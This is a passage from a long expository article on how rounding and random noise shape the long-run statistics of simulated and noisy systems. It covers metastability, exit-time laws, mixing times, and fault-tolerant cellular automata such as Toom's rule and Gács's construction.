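At a billion steps a second, a computer would complete a cycle of 42 million steps in about a twentieth of a second. In this case, a histogram of the main cycle was still almost indistinguishable from the correct long-run distribution. Cycles become far longer with more variables. If the random-map model held for ten double-precision variables with 2⁵³⁰ joint states, the average cycle would have more than 10⁷⁹ steps.

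The estimate applies only when the rounded map scatters its values roughly as a random choice would, and the doubling map is far too orderly for that. Lanford's second map, x → 1 − 2x², is the logistic map with r = 4 in different coordinates. Of 1,000 random starts, 890 fell into its fixed point at −1, which an exact orbit almost never does. This probably happens because the map's peak is flat, so tens of millions of neighbouring machine numbers there are rounded to 1 at the first step and sent to −1 at the next.

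Lanford suggested that averages over m steps are trustworthy if m is much larger than log N and much smaller than √N, where N is the number of states. A run of that length is long enough to diverge from the exact orbit with the same starting point, but too short for the finite number of states to matter. He proposed this as something mathematicians should try to prove, and did not prove it himself.

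### Errors in computed averages

Simulated averages can be wrong well before an orbit visibly repeats. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) recounts how Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang demonstrated a systematic error in simulations of the generalised Bernoulli map, x → βx mod 1, in 2019. Averaging over more runs does not remove such an error, because it reduces only sampling error.

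Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, measured such errors for the logistic map with r = 4, the doubling map, and generalised Bernoulli maps with β = 4/3 and β ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. They tested each map at every precision from 1 to 24 significant bits, where 24 bits is ordinary single precision. They tracked the probability of every representable number between 0 and 1, more than a billion of them at 24 bits, instead of sampling orbits. They defined the error as the smallest average distance the probability must be moved to turn the computed distribution into the correct one.

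Rounding causes trouble by merging orbits. If two numbers round to the same successor, their orbits are identical from then on, and a number that is nobody's successor never appears again. The set of reachable numbers can therefore only shrink. The table gives the results for the logistic map with ordinary rounding to the nearest value:

| Significant bits | Numbers still reachable after 100 steps | Steps before averages from a correct start are off by 0.01 | Smallest error from an evenly spread start |
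|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | under 1 million | 381 | 0.0005, after 95 steps |
| 11 | 125 | 12 | 0.005, after 14 steps |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.03, after 4 steps |

Longer runs can make the averages worse. At 24 bits, the error from an evenly spread start fell to 0.0005 after 95 steps but was eventually about 0.097, roughly 200 times larger. At 23 bits, the eventual error was only 0.016, so more precision does not always help either.

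Ah-Weng and Coveney also proved a limit on how long averaging can stay accurate. If orbits take τ steps on average to reach their final cycles, then on average at most a fraction τ/n of n successive observations comes from before the orbit reaches its cycle. On an interval of length 1, the error is at least L − τ/n, where L is the average distance from a point of the correct distribution to the nearest number on a final cycle. Once n is much larger than τ, the error cannot be much below L. They recommend averaging over many short runs instead of a few long ones.

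These maps have one variable, so they run out of states unusually quickly. Weather services already use single precision, and climate models have given encouraging results at even lower precision. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest this may explain these successes. But the pressure to use fewer bits is growing, because chip makers now design for AI workloads. Nvidia cut double-precision throughput by about 97% and raised 4-bit throughput by 50% between two recent HGX systems, the B200 and the B300.

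### Rounding compared with random noise

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, favouring the nearer one so that the average error is zero. If the computer stores only whole numbers and the exact result is 100.3, it stores 101 with probability 0.3 and 100 otherwise. Ordinary rounding would always give 100, so a simulation that starts at 100 and adds 0.3 at every step would stay at 100. Karp and Jansson (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty of direct numerical simulation under the influence of rounding and noise*, cite such stagnation as a reason to test stochastic rounding in turbulence simulations. They compared both kinds of rounding with added white noise.

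In Ah-Weng and Coveney's experiments, stochastic rounding greatly reduced the error at some precisions and increased it at others. For the golden-ratio map at 24 bits, the error after 10,000 steps was about 165 times smaller than with ordinary rounding. At 11 bits, it was 2.4 times larger.

Stochastic rounding can do harm because it adds no error when the exact result is representable. The logistic map with r = 4 leaves 0 and 3/4 unchanged, and every step of both calculations is exact. An orbit that lands on either number therefore stays there, and with few bits, orbits soon land on one of them. For the doubling map, every calculation is exact, so orbits collapse to 0 in the same way under both kinds of rounding. In floating-point arithmetic the collapse takes up to 149 steps, because the format includes very small numbers.

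Random noise of about one part in 10¹⁶ is enough to restore the correct statistics of the doubling map. Replacing the zero that enters on the right with a coin toss changes x by at most 2⁻⁵³ per step. After 53 steps all the digits are coin tosses, so each of the 2⁵³ possible values is equally likely, whatever the starting value.

Rounding can therefore act like random noise over a limited number of steps, but not in general or in the long run. *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* (2020) cites proofs that some properties of rounded orbits approach probabilistic laws as the rounding becomes finer. Lanford thought adding randomness to the model would make the success of simulations much easier to explain, but he regarded this as cheating because the computer's steps are deterministic.

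The difference matters for the theorem of Braverman, Grigo and Rojas that random noise makes long-run statistics computable. Their noise moves the state at every step, wherever it is, and can carry it from one region to another, whereas a rounded orbit cannot leave a cycle once it has entered it. When Lanford ran his first map on a grid of 2²³ points, 65% of the starting values ended in one cycle and 35% in another, so the computed long-run distribution depended on the starting value even though the exact map has a single physical measure.

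## From 1970: how long noisy systems stay in one condition

Random noise can carry a system out of a region that it would never leave under the exact rule, but this may take an extremely long time. A condition is metastable if a noisy system eventually leaves it, but only after a time far longer than the system took to settle into it. For example, very pure water can stay liquid for a long time below its freezing point, until a chance fluctuation forms a large enough crystal.

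In papers published in 1969 and 1970, the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell found that, when the noise is weak, such waits grow exponentially longer as the noise level falls.

### The cost of moving against the dynamics

Imagine a ball moving through thick syrup in a landscape with two valleys. Its position X follows

dX = −V′(X) dt + √(2ε) dW, with V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

Here V is the height of the landscape, so the first term moves the ball downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The second term is noise, which adds a Gaussian displacement with variance 2εΔt over a short time Δt. The valley floors are at −1 and 1. The hilltop between them is at 0 and is 1/4 higher than the floors. Without noise, a ball that starts to the left of 0 rolls towards −1 and never crosses 0.

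To climb, the ball must move at some velocity v when the rule prescribes b = −V′. The noise has to supply the difference, (v − b)Δt, and the probability of this is proportional to exp(−(v − b)²Δt/4ε). Multiplying over successive intervals gives the whole path a probability of roughly e^(−S/ε), where

S = ¼ ∫ (v − b)² dt.

S measures how far the path departs from the rule. It is zero for a path that follows the rule and positive for any path out of the valley, so the probability of a path out of the valley falls exponentially as ε shrinks.

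The ball is most likely to climb along the path with the least action, ¼∫(v − b)² dt. Because b = −V′, (v − b)² equals (v − V′)² + 4vV′, and the integral of vV′ over time is the height gained. The action is therefore the height gained, which is 1/4, plus ¼∫(v − V′)² dt. It approaches its lower bound of 1/4 when v = V′, which means that the ball retraces in reverse the path it would take rolling down. Climbing at a constant speed of 1 has an action of about 0.394. At ε = 0.02, this makes the constant-speed path about 1,300 times less likely than the reversed path, so successful escapes mostly stay close to the reversed one.

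The quasi-potential of a point measures the least that noise must push the system to move it there from the stable state, however long the path takes. In this example it is the height above the valley floor, but it also exists for systems without such a landscape, such as those whose dynamics circulate. In these systems, fast recovery from small disturbances is a poor guide to how long a condition will last. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, gives the example of a plankton model with two stable states. One recovers about twice as fast as the other, but the system spent 64% of a long simulation near the slower one.

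The exit-time law estimates the mean of τ, the first time the system leaves a region around a stable state. If Q is the lowest quasi-potential on the region's boundary, then ε log E[τ] approaches Q as ε falls to zero, so the mean exit time is roughly e^(Q/ε). Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, sketches the proof by dividing time into equal intervals and treating each as an attempt to escape. Each attempt succeeds with probability about e^(−Q/ε), so an escape takes about e^(Q/ε) attempts on average. The starting point within the region hardly matters, because the system almost always relaxes to the stable state before escaping.

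Martin Day proved in 1983 that the waiting time has an exponential distribution in the limit of weak noise. A system that has already stayed in one condition for a million years therefore has the same expected remaining wait as one that has just entered it.

### The double well in numbers

The exit-time law gives only the exponent. For a landscape in one dimension, the Eyring-Kramers formula also gives the factor in front of it:

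E[τ] ≈ 2π / √(V″(valley) · |V″(hilltop)|) · e^(barrier/ε).

In the example, V″(x) = 3x² − 1, which is 2 at the valley floors and −1 at the hilltop. The factor is therefore 2π/√2, about 4.44, and the barrier is 1/4.

| Noise level ε | Barrier divided by ε | Mean time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | about 660 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | about 1.2 million |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.005 | 50 | about 2.3 × 10²² |

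The ball settles near a valley floor within a few time units at all these noise levels. At ε = 0.02 it typically strays about 0.1 from the floor, and an observer could not tell from this small jitter that it will eventually cross.

The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived the one-dimensional formula in 1940, but a full proof for several dimensions came only in 2004, according to Berglund. Mathematicians are still extending these laws. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) treats particles with inertia, and *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (2025) treats systems whose rule changes over time. *Uniform Large Deviations, Barrier Identity and the Néel–Arrhenius Law* (2026) proves an exit-time law for a model of magnetisation, even though the model's noise does not act in every direction.

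Long waits can also occur in systems with many particles, even when the noise is not weak. *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds for Mean-Field Interacting Diffusions on the Circle* (Banerjee, 2026) studies N particles that move around a circle, influence one another, and each receive random noise of a fixed strength. The individual particles are very noisy, but their overall distribution fluctuates less as N grows. Banerjee proved that if this distribution starts in a well that is not the deepest, it stays there for a time of about e^(ND), where D measures the well's depth. If D = 0.1, this is about 22,000 time units for 100 particles and more than 10⁴³ for 1,000. In the usual equation for an infinite population, the distribution never leaves the well, and the equation is accurate for about the same length of time. Models of opinion dynamics and some models of noisy transformers,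 the neural networks behind language models, have this form, although Banerjee's conclusions about transformers depend on further conditions.

### How long the long run takes

The mixing time of a random process is the number of steps it needs to come close to its long-run distribution from the worst possible start. By convention, "close" means that the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

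A two-state chain switches state with probability q at each step, where 0 < q < 1. After t steps it is in its starting state with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t. Its only long-run distribution is half and half for every such q, but its mixing time is about 0.35/q when q is small.

If the chain takes one step a second and q is 10⁻¹², the mixing time is about 11,000 years. Someone who watches it for a century has a 99.7% chance of seeing no switch, so their records will probably show only one state, not the half-and-half split of the long-run distribution. The long-run distribution can even favour a state the observer is unlikely to see. If the chain leaves the first state with probability 10⁻¹² per step and the second with probability 10⁻¹⁴, it spends 99% of the long run in the second state, but a chain that starts in the first will almost certainly still be there after a century.

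A short record of such a system may not reveal how slowly it mixes. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) studies the average mixing time, which weights each starting state by its long-run probability. It proves that, for certain families of chains, any method that reliably estimates this time for every chain in the family from a single record needs a record whose length grows at least in proportion to the mixing time. In one of these families, each chain has two regions and switches between them with probability 1/R per step, so a record much shorter than R steps would probably contain no switches.

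Mixing time is measured from the worst start, so a long mixing time does not prove that mixing is slow from a typical one. *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model* (2026) describes a shallow valley that is negligible on the longest timescale of a magnet model but still slows mixing exponentially. *Sequential Dynamics in Ising Spin Glasses* (2025) notes that most proofs of slow mixing leave open whether typical starts mix quickly, a question researchers still understand poorly.

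### Statistics before escape

The quasi-stationary distribution describes a system that has stayed in a region for a long time. For example, take the chain from the opening section, which moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.2. Suppose B can also lead, with probability one in a million, to a third state, C, which the chain can never leave.

The long-run distribution gives C probability 1, but reaching C takes about three million steps on average. Among runs that have not yet reached C, the shares in A and B come close to 2/3 and 1/3 within about ten steps. The quasi-stationary distribution is therefore almost exactly the long-run distribution of the original chain, and it describes nearly everything an observer would see before the chain reaches C.

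*Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) defines a region as metastable if the system takes much longer to leave it than to reach its quasi-stationary distribution. Once the system has reached that distribution, the remaining time to exit is exactly exponentially distributed and independent of where the system exits.

Extinction is one example. In some species, a population below a critical size tends to die out, while a larger one tends to grow to a stable level. Chance eventually kills off the larger population too, so the long-run distribution of such a model has all its weight on zero. That makes the eventual state trivial to predict, but an ecologist would want to know about the thriving population that comes before it. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (2026) proves that a model of this kind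 has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution when the system is large, and that the extinction rate falls exponentially with system size.

### A finite noisy computer

A computer with finite memory and random faults has the same two kinds of statistics. If each bit of its memory, including the bits that hold the program, can flip at every step with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, the machine can pass from any configuration to any other in a single step, though usually with tiny probability. A finite chain with this property has one long-run distribution, which it approaches from every start. *Zero-Freeness is All You Need* (2025) gives the general condition.

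The machine's eventual statistics are therefore the same for every program and input a user could load. They are computable, as the opening section explained, although slow mixing can enlarge the constants hidden in algorithms for noisy systems. But they give no information about any particular program's result, because they apply only after noise has erased it.

Redundancy can postpone this for a very long time. If a computer stores a bit as 21 copies that each flip independently with probability 0.01 per step, and a perfect vote then resets all the copies to the majority value, the stored bit changes only when at least 11 copies flip in the same step. This has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per step. At a billion steps a second, the bit changes about once a year with 21 copies and about once in 12 million years with 31. In both cases the long-run distribution is half zeros and half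 ones, whatever value the user stored. Some systems, such as the cellular automaton known as Toom's rule, achieve similar lifetimes without a central vote. The memory lifetime of Toom's rule grows exponentially with the width of its grid.

A proof that noise makes a computer's long-run statistics computable therefore does not show that anyone can predict the computer's useful work, because the computer may do all of that work during a metastable period that ends long after people have stopped using it.

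### What it costs to find the wells and barriers

Someone who knows a system's wells and barriers can often predict its metastable behaviour without simulating it. At ε = 0.01, simulating one crossing of the double well would take about 3 × 10¹¹ time units, whereas the Eyring-Kramers formula gives the average crossing time with a one-line calculation. With many wells, a much simpler process that jumps between them at fixed rates can replace the full dynamics. *Mathematical foundations of Accelerated Molecular Dynamics methods* (2018) describes how researchers simulate molecules this way, with rates from the Eyring-Kramers formula, and examines when the approximation is valid. Such a shortcut is an example of what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility.

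However, finding the wells and barriers can take a lot of computation. Yan reviews two main approaches. One computes the quasi-potential on a grid of points and reliably finds the most likely path, but it is practical mainly in two or three dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has a million points in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten.

The other approach starts with a guessed path between two known wells and gradually improves it. It can handle systems with many variables, but it may settle on a path that is more likely than nearby paths without being the most likely overall. In one standard test model, a search that starts on the straight line between the wells never leaves it, even when a curved path is more likely. The method also needs a separate run for each ordered pair of wells, or 90 runs for ten wells and 999,000 for a thousand.

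A small error in the barrier height can greatly change the predicted wait because the height is in the exponent. In the double well at ε = 0.01, overestimating the barrier by 10% makes the predicted wait about 12 times too long. Missing a well can be worse. Berglund describes a landscape with three wells where a system that starts in the shallowest is very unlikely to visit a deeper side well before reaching the deepest one. Those rare visits last so long that they still determine the average time to reach the deepest well. For example, if 999 runs in 1,000 take about a thousand steps and the other takes a billion, the average is about a million steps.

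In a computer, the number of wells grows exponentially with memory. A reliable 100-bit memory has 2¹⁰⁰ metastable patterns, too many to list. A designer does not need to list them, because every stored bit has the same protection and one calculation gives the failure rate for all the bits. But that calculation predicts only how long the computer will keep working correctly. Predicting its output during that time still requires running the program or finding a shortcut specific to it.

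## From 1974: cellular automata that keep information under noise

Von Neumann's noisy circuits rely on wires between distant parts, and a designer can give each part its own function. In a cellular automaton, every cell has finitely many states and follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. For the automaton to keep information under noise, this one rule must also correct the errors.

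In the usual noise model, faults occur independently with probability ε, and each fault puts a cell in a random state. The cells that do the repairs can fail too, as von Neumann's voting gates can.

A noisy automaton is forgetful ("ergodic" in the literature) if it converges to the same distribution from every starting pattern. Every finite automaton with this noise is forgetful, like the finite noisy computer in the previous section. Only an infinite grid can keep information forever, but infinite grids also matter for finite machines. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács 2018, a later version of a 2001 paper) proves that if the infinite automaton is forgetful, enlarging a finite grid beyond a certain size no longer lengthens its memory.

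With enough noise, every automaton is forgetful. But according to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, Georgii Kurdyumov showed in 1980 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a probabilistic automaton is forgetful, even if all its transition probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1. His result allows transitions with probability 0, so it does not directly cover noise that can put any cell in any state.

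### Toom's rule

A group of mathematicians in Moscow began to study these automata in the early 1960s, and one of their first problems was to find one that keeps information about its initial state under noise. An obvious candidate on a square grid, in which each cell takes the majority state of itself and its four neighbours, does not reliably repair even small errors. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2018) points out that a two-by-two block of 1s surrounded by 0s never shrinks, because each cell in the block and two of its four neighbours are in state 1, which is three cells out of five.

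Without noise, larger squares do not shrink either. Unbiased noise wears down a square of side n in about n² steps, but if the faults favour 1s, a large island of 1s grows. Voting pushes the island's edge inwards at a speed of about 1/n, while biased faults push it outwards at a speed that does not depend on n.

In the early 1970s, Andrei Toom found rules that avoid this problem. In the best known, each cell takes the majority state of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose a three-by-three square of 1s is surrounded by 0s. The cell in its north-eastern corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. The two cells next to it then also have 0s to their north and east, so they change at the next step, and the process continues diagonally towards the south-west. The number of 1s falls from 9 to 8, 6, 3, 1 and then 0. A square of side n disappears in 2n − 1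 steps.

The same happens to an island of any shape. Any island fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle in the south-west and the long side facing north-east. At every step, the long side moves in by one cell and the other two sides stay where they are. The island therefore shrinks at a constant speed, however large it is. Weak noise slows this down but does not stop it, even if all the faults favour the island's state.

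This picture is not yet a proof, because new faults keep appearing while old islands shrink. Toom's proof counts patterns of faults, like the threshold calculation for the surface code. If a cell is wrong, some combination of earlier faults must be responsible. Toom showed how to pick out a structure containing k of these faults, in such a way that there are at most cᵏ possible structures for some constant c. All k faults occur with probability at most εᵏ, so the probability that the cell is wrong is at most

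cε + (cε)² + (cε)³ + …

This is small when ε is small, and it does not depend on how long the automaton has been running. If the grid starts with all 0s or all 1s, most cells therefore have their starting value at every later time, so the infinite grid keeps one bit forever. The proofs guarantee this only for very weak noise, but simulations suggest that it holds up to about ε = 0.06.

The proof assumes only that, for any k chosen places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most εᵏ. The faults can therefore be dependent or biased, and an adversary can even choose them within that limit. But large bursts must be extremely rare. With ε = 0.01, a burst that strikes 30 given cells at once, as many as the qubits in Google's bursts, can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰.

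Toom's rule preserves one bit of information about its starting pattern and little else. A picture drawn on the grid would soon disappear, although the background colour would remain. In *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata*, Ponselet (2013) proved that, for a set of starting patterns, a class of automata including Toom's rule converges exponentially fast to the distribution in which one state predominates.

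### Which rules erode islands

Toom also found a geometric test for erosion. It applies to two-state rules that are monotone, meaning that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. Under such a rule, certain sets of neighbours force a cell to become 0 when they are all 0. The rule erases every finite island of 1s if and only if the smallest convex shapes around these sets have no point common to all of them.

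For Toom's rule, any two of the three voting cells force the result. The shapes include the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point, so the rule passes. For the five-cell majority, any three cells force the result. Any three that leave out the centre include two on opposite sides of it, so every shape contains the centre and the rule fails.

Toom proved that if a monotone two-state rule passes the test, it keeps a grid of 0s almost intact under weak noise. To store a bit, a rule must also erase islands of 0s in a sea of 1s. Toom's rule does, because it treats the two states alike.

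### How long a finite grid remembers

On a finite grid, the bit eventually disappears. Gács reports a theorem that gives a lower bound on how long this takes on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. If the side of the grid is at least a certain constant times log L, then at every step up to L, each cell is wrong with probability at most a constant times ε. The guaranteed lifetime therefore grows exponentially with the side, and doubling the side squares it, for example from a million steps to a million million.

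We can expect the lifetime to depend on the side length of the grid rather than on the number of cells, because m simultaneous faults on an m × m grid can create a row of errors that runs all the way around it. Such a row does not erode, because each cell in it and its eastern neighbour are both wrong and form a majority against the correct northern neighbour.

Ponselet's results for infinite grids support the same conclusion. In two dimensions, the probability that every cell in a block is in the minority state falls exponentially with the block's diameter. Roberto Fernández and Toom had already shown that in some of these automata it falls no faster. If errors were independent, it would fall exponentially with the number of cells, which is much faster.

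### Universal computation in three dimensions

Peter Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule in 1988 to build a noisy automaton that can carry out any computation. They started with an arbitrary one-dimensional automaton, which may be a universal computer, and replaced each of its cells with a plane of identical copies. The planes stand side by side. At each step, every plane first applies Toom's rule to correct errors. Each copy then applies the one-dimensional rule, using the matching copies in the two neighbouring planes, after which noise can introduce new errors.

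The noisy automaton takes one step for each step of the original. For a computation that uses N cells for L steps, each plane needs a side proportional to log(NL). Going from a million cells and a million steps to a billion of each makes the side 1.5 times as long, so every symbol needs 2.25 times as many copies.

With infinite planes, the computation can go on forever, and undecidability persists despite the noise. Suppose the original automaton runs a program and sets a flag in one particular cell if the program halts. If the program halts, each copy of that cell in the noisy automaton shows the flag from then on with probability close to 1. If it never halts, that probability stays close to 0. An algorithm that could tell whether this probability ever exceeds one half would therefore solve the halting problem.

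Gács points out that heat is an obstacle to building this automaton at arbitrary size. Error correction releases heat, and in a solid block each cell would need its own path for that heat to escape. A flat or one-dimensional automaton could release it sideways. Gács also constructed a two-dimensional automaton that computes reliably, using a constant factor more cells and a logarithmic factor more time than the original computation.

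### The positive rates conjecture

In one dimension, majority voting does not keep information under noise. If each cell takes the majority state of itself and its two neighbours, an island of ten 1s in a line of 0s stays as it is, because each end cell has a neighbour inside the island. Noise moves the two ends back and forth at random. The island eventually disappears, but the average time this takes is infinite, and many other islands form in the meantime. The states of a cell's neighbours at the left end of an island also don't show whether the 1s on its right or the 0s on its left are the errors.

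Lawrence Gray proved that this problem affects all one-dimensional rules that are monotone, have two states and use only nearest neighbours. Under noise, cellular automata with these rules eventually lose all information about their initial state. He published the proof for cells that update at random times in 1982 and the harder proof, for cells that update simultaneously, in 1987.

Toom's test suggests why monotone rules are at a disadvantage on a line, where none can erase islands of both kinds. Convex shapes on a line are intervals, and any collection of intervals without a common point includes two that do not overlap. A rule that erased both kinds of island would therefore have two sets of neighbours that force a 0, A on the left and B on the right, and two that force a 1, C on the left and D on the right. A and D must share a cell p, since otherwise the neighbours could force a 0 and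 a 1 at the same time. B and C must share a cell q for the same reason. But then p would be both to the left of q, because A is to the left of B, and to the right of q, because D is to the right of C, which is impossible. In a plane, three segments can meet in pairs without a common point by forming a triangle, as they do in Toom's rule.

The Ising model of a magnet, from physics, gave another reason for pessimism. In this model, each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. In two or more dimensions, the atoms stay mostly aligned at low temperatures, so the magnet can store a bit. In one dimension, they do not stay aligned at any temperature above absolute zero, because reversing a block of atoms takes energy only at the block's two ends, however long it is.

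These results led to the positive rates conjecture, which held that every one-dimensional automaton is forgetful if noise can put any cell in any state. The name refers to the requirement that all transitions have positive probabilities, or positive rates in continuous time. The evidence for the conjecture came from monotone rules and systems in equilibrium, but cellular automata need not be monotone or in equilibrium. In 1978 Gács, Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published a simple two-state rule that is not monotone and, without noise, erases islands of either state. Kihong Park later showed that this rule becomes forgetful if the faults strongly favour one state.

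### Colonies that simulate larger cells

Kurdyumov sketched a counterexample to the conjecture in 1978 but did not work out the details. Gács worked them out in 1986, and his 2001 paper extended the result to cells that update at random times. In his automaton, groups of cells act as larger cells, groups of those act as still larger ones, and so on without end.

Törmä (2021), in *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata*, describes a simplified version of the mechanism without errors. Each cell stores an address from 0 to Q − 1, an age from 0 to U − 1, and some data. A run of Q cells with consecutive addresses forms a colony, which goes through a work period of U steps:

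- Each colony copies its data onto two tracks called mailboxes, which carry the copies to the neighbouring colonies at one cell per step.
- A marker moves through the colony like the head of a Turing machine. It reads the colony's data and the two mailboxes and computes a new state.
- The marker writes this state into the colony, and all the ages return to 0.

A colony thus does in U steps what a single cell of another automaton does in one.

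Each cell also keeps copies of its neighbours' addresses, ages and data, so a vote among three cells can repair an isolated fault in one step. This vote cannot repair a burst of faults that destroys an entire colony. But a destroyed colony is only one faulty cell at the level of the larger cells, and its healthy neighbours at that level can repair it in the same way. If a burst destroys several larger cells, the next level repairs the damage.

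Damage becomes much rarer from level to level because a colony fails only if at least two separate bursts strike the same stretch of space and time. If each stretch has 1,000 opportunities for a fault, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, two faults occur in the same stretch with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. With the same number of opportunities at the following levels, the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁹ and then to 10⁻³². The real colonies differ in size, but the failure probability is still roughly squared at each level.

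For the hierarchy to continue forever, the larger cells must follow a rule that makes them form colonies too, so the rule has to include a way to compute itself. A large enough colony has the space and time to compute the rule, because the rule's description grows far more slowly than the colony. Faults could alter a description stored in the colony's cells, so Gács built the simulation directly into the cells' own rule. The automaton remains universal because colonies can still run any other program stored as data.

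### When the colonies themselves are damaged

The most difficult faults affect the division into colonies. If a cell's address doesn't fit those of its neighbours, the cell erases itself, and healthy neighbours later rebuild it. But a burst can produce a stretch of cells that looks normal. In Gács's example, two neighbouring colonies disappear and a new one appears in the middle of the gap, half a colony's length out of place. The addresses inside the new colony all fit together. Where it meets an old colony, the cells have no way to determine which of the two is in the wrong place.

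Gács solved this problem by generalising the automaton to allow misplaced colonies. Its cells can have gaps between them and can appear and disappear. A misplaced colony then counts as a misplaced larger cell, which the rules at the next level can remove. Much of the proof shows that the cells recover from any such disorder after a short time.

The finished automaton can store a string of data and carry out any computation. Gács found it surprising that keeping one bit in one dimension seems to need almost all the machinery of general reliable computation. He also proved that the initial pattern can be very simple. If the automaton only has to remember one bit, every cell can start in the same state, and the colonies form by themselves.

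On a line of N cells, the probability that a stored symbol is wrong after t steps is less than the sum of a constant times ε and t·ε^h, where h = N^(c/log log N) for some constant c. The memory is therefore guaranteed to last about (1/ε)^h steps, which grows faster than any power of N but slower than an exponential in N. The automaton is far from practical because its cells have a very large number of states, and nobody has found a simple one-dimensional automaton that keeps information under noise.

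### Checking the proof

The 2001 paper fills more than 220 pages of the *Journal of Statistical Physics*. Gács thanks the logician Robert Solovay, who read parts of it and found important errors. Gray, whose theorems had supported the conjecture, was a referee and discussed the paper with Gács in detail.

Gray also wrote a 44-page introduction, *A reader's guide to Gacs's "positive rates" paper*, which appeared immediately before the paper in the journal. Törmä describes the guide as a condensed version of the construction that leaves out most of the technical details, so it is easier to follow but is not a second full proof. Bruno Durand, Andrei Romashchenko and Alexander Shen later applied the construction's self-simulation to tilings of the plane, and Gács and Ilir Çapuni adapted its ideas to Turing machines.

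Later proofs use the counterexample as an established theorem, including one that builds an automaton with a very unusual response to noise.

### An automaton that needs noise to remember

Toom and Gács proved that their automata keep information at every sufficiently low noise level. But an automaton that keeps information at one noise level can lose it at a lower one. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A Perturbed Cellular Automaton with Two Phase Transitions for the Ergodicity*, constructed a one-dimensional automaton that loses information at all noise levels below some ε₁, keeps it at a higher level ε₂, and loses it again at all levels above some still higher ε₃.

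The automaton has two layers. The first is Gács's automaton, and the second introduces errors into it. Each cell of the second layer contains a counter that goes up by one at every step and returns to 0 after k steps. Whenever the counter reaches 0, it resets the cell above it in the first layer to a fixed symbol. Gács's automaton can easily repair these resets if they happen at scattered times.

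The second layer also contains arrows, which faults create at random. An arrow moves one cell to the right per step for a limited time and synchronises the counters it passes. Synchronised counters reach 0 together and wipe a stretch of the first layer at once. Information moves at most one cell per step, so it cannot cross a stretch longer than k cells before the next wipe.

When noise is very weak, arrows usually last for their full lifetime, and the stretches they synchronise stay in step for a long time. These stretches block the flow of information from the past, so the automaton loses the information about its initial state. At the noise rate ε₂, faults randomise the counters often enough to break up the long stretches, so the resets are almost as scattered as ordinary noise. When the noise rate is near 1, the noise itself destroys all the information.

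Marsan and colleagues proved that such an automaton exists, but it is too large to build. In their proof, ε₂ is 1/ln ln ln k. Even for ε₂ = 0.1, k would have to be e raised to a power with 9,566 digits, and Gács's automaton can probably tolerate only much weaker noise than that.

The result still shows that finding a system reliable at one noise level does not prove that it will be reliable with less noisy components. Installing such components in this automaton could destroy its memory. Conversely, a system that loses information at very low noise may still keep it at a higher level. Separate proofs show that Toom's rule and each of the circuits and codes described earlier remain reliable at lower noise levels.

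Marsan and colleagues proved that this automaton switches between losing and keeping information at least twice as the noise increases. The exact number of transitions is unknown, as it is for Gács's original automaton. With no noise, their automaton also keeps information, because the initial differences between its counters last forever. Its behaviour therefore changes abruptly as soon as any noise is added.

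## From the 1980s: what remains as noise shrinks to zero

A deterministic system usually has many invariant measures, but a noisy one often has only one long-run distribution. As the noise weakens, this distribution may approach one of the noiseless system's invariant measures, which would single out the measure that matters in practice. In *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?*, Lai-Sang Young credits Andrei Kolmogorov with the idea that such limits are the measures people can observe. Kolmogorov also presented Freidlin and Wentzell's early note on the question, *The limiting behavior of the invariant measure under small perturbations* (1969), to the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

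Let μ_ε be a long-run distribution at noise level ε. A zero-noise limit is any distribution that μ_ε approaches along some sequence of noise levels falling to zero. If the rule is continuous and the states fill a closed, bounded region, at least one zero-noise limit exists, and every such limit is an invariant measure of the noiseless rule. Different sequences of noise levels can give different limits.

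An invariant measure is *stochastically stable* for a class of noise if μ_ε converges to it for every kind of noise in the class.

### Noise that chooses between two wells

The limit is simplest when a system has only one resting state. *Large deviations from a stable steady state for damped dispersive PDEs* (2026) studies this case for wave equations with friction and random kicks. As the kicks weaken, the long-run distribution concentrates at the resting state, and the probability of finding the system far from it falls exponentially.

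With two stable states, the limit can depend on small details of the noise. In the double well of the earlier section, both valleys are 1/4 deep, so if the noise is equally strong everywhere, the limit puts half the probability at each valley floor. If the variance of the noise is instead 25% larger to the right of the hilltop, the right-hand barrier works like one of height 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the ball escapes from the right more easily than from the left. It spends about 1.12·e^(0.05/ε) times as long on the left as on the right. The left valley's share is about 75% at ε = 0.05, 93% at ε = 0.02 and 99.4% at ε = 0.01, and the limit puts all the probability at the left valley floor. If the noise is stronger on the left, the limit puts all the probability at the right valley floor.

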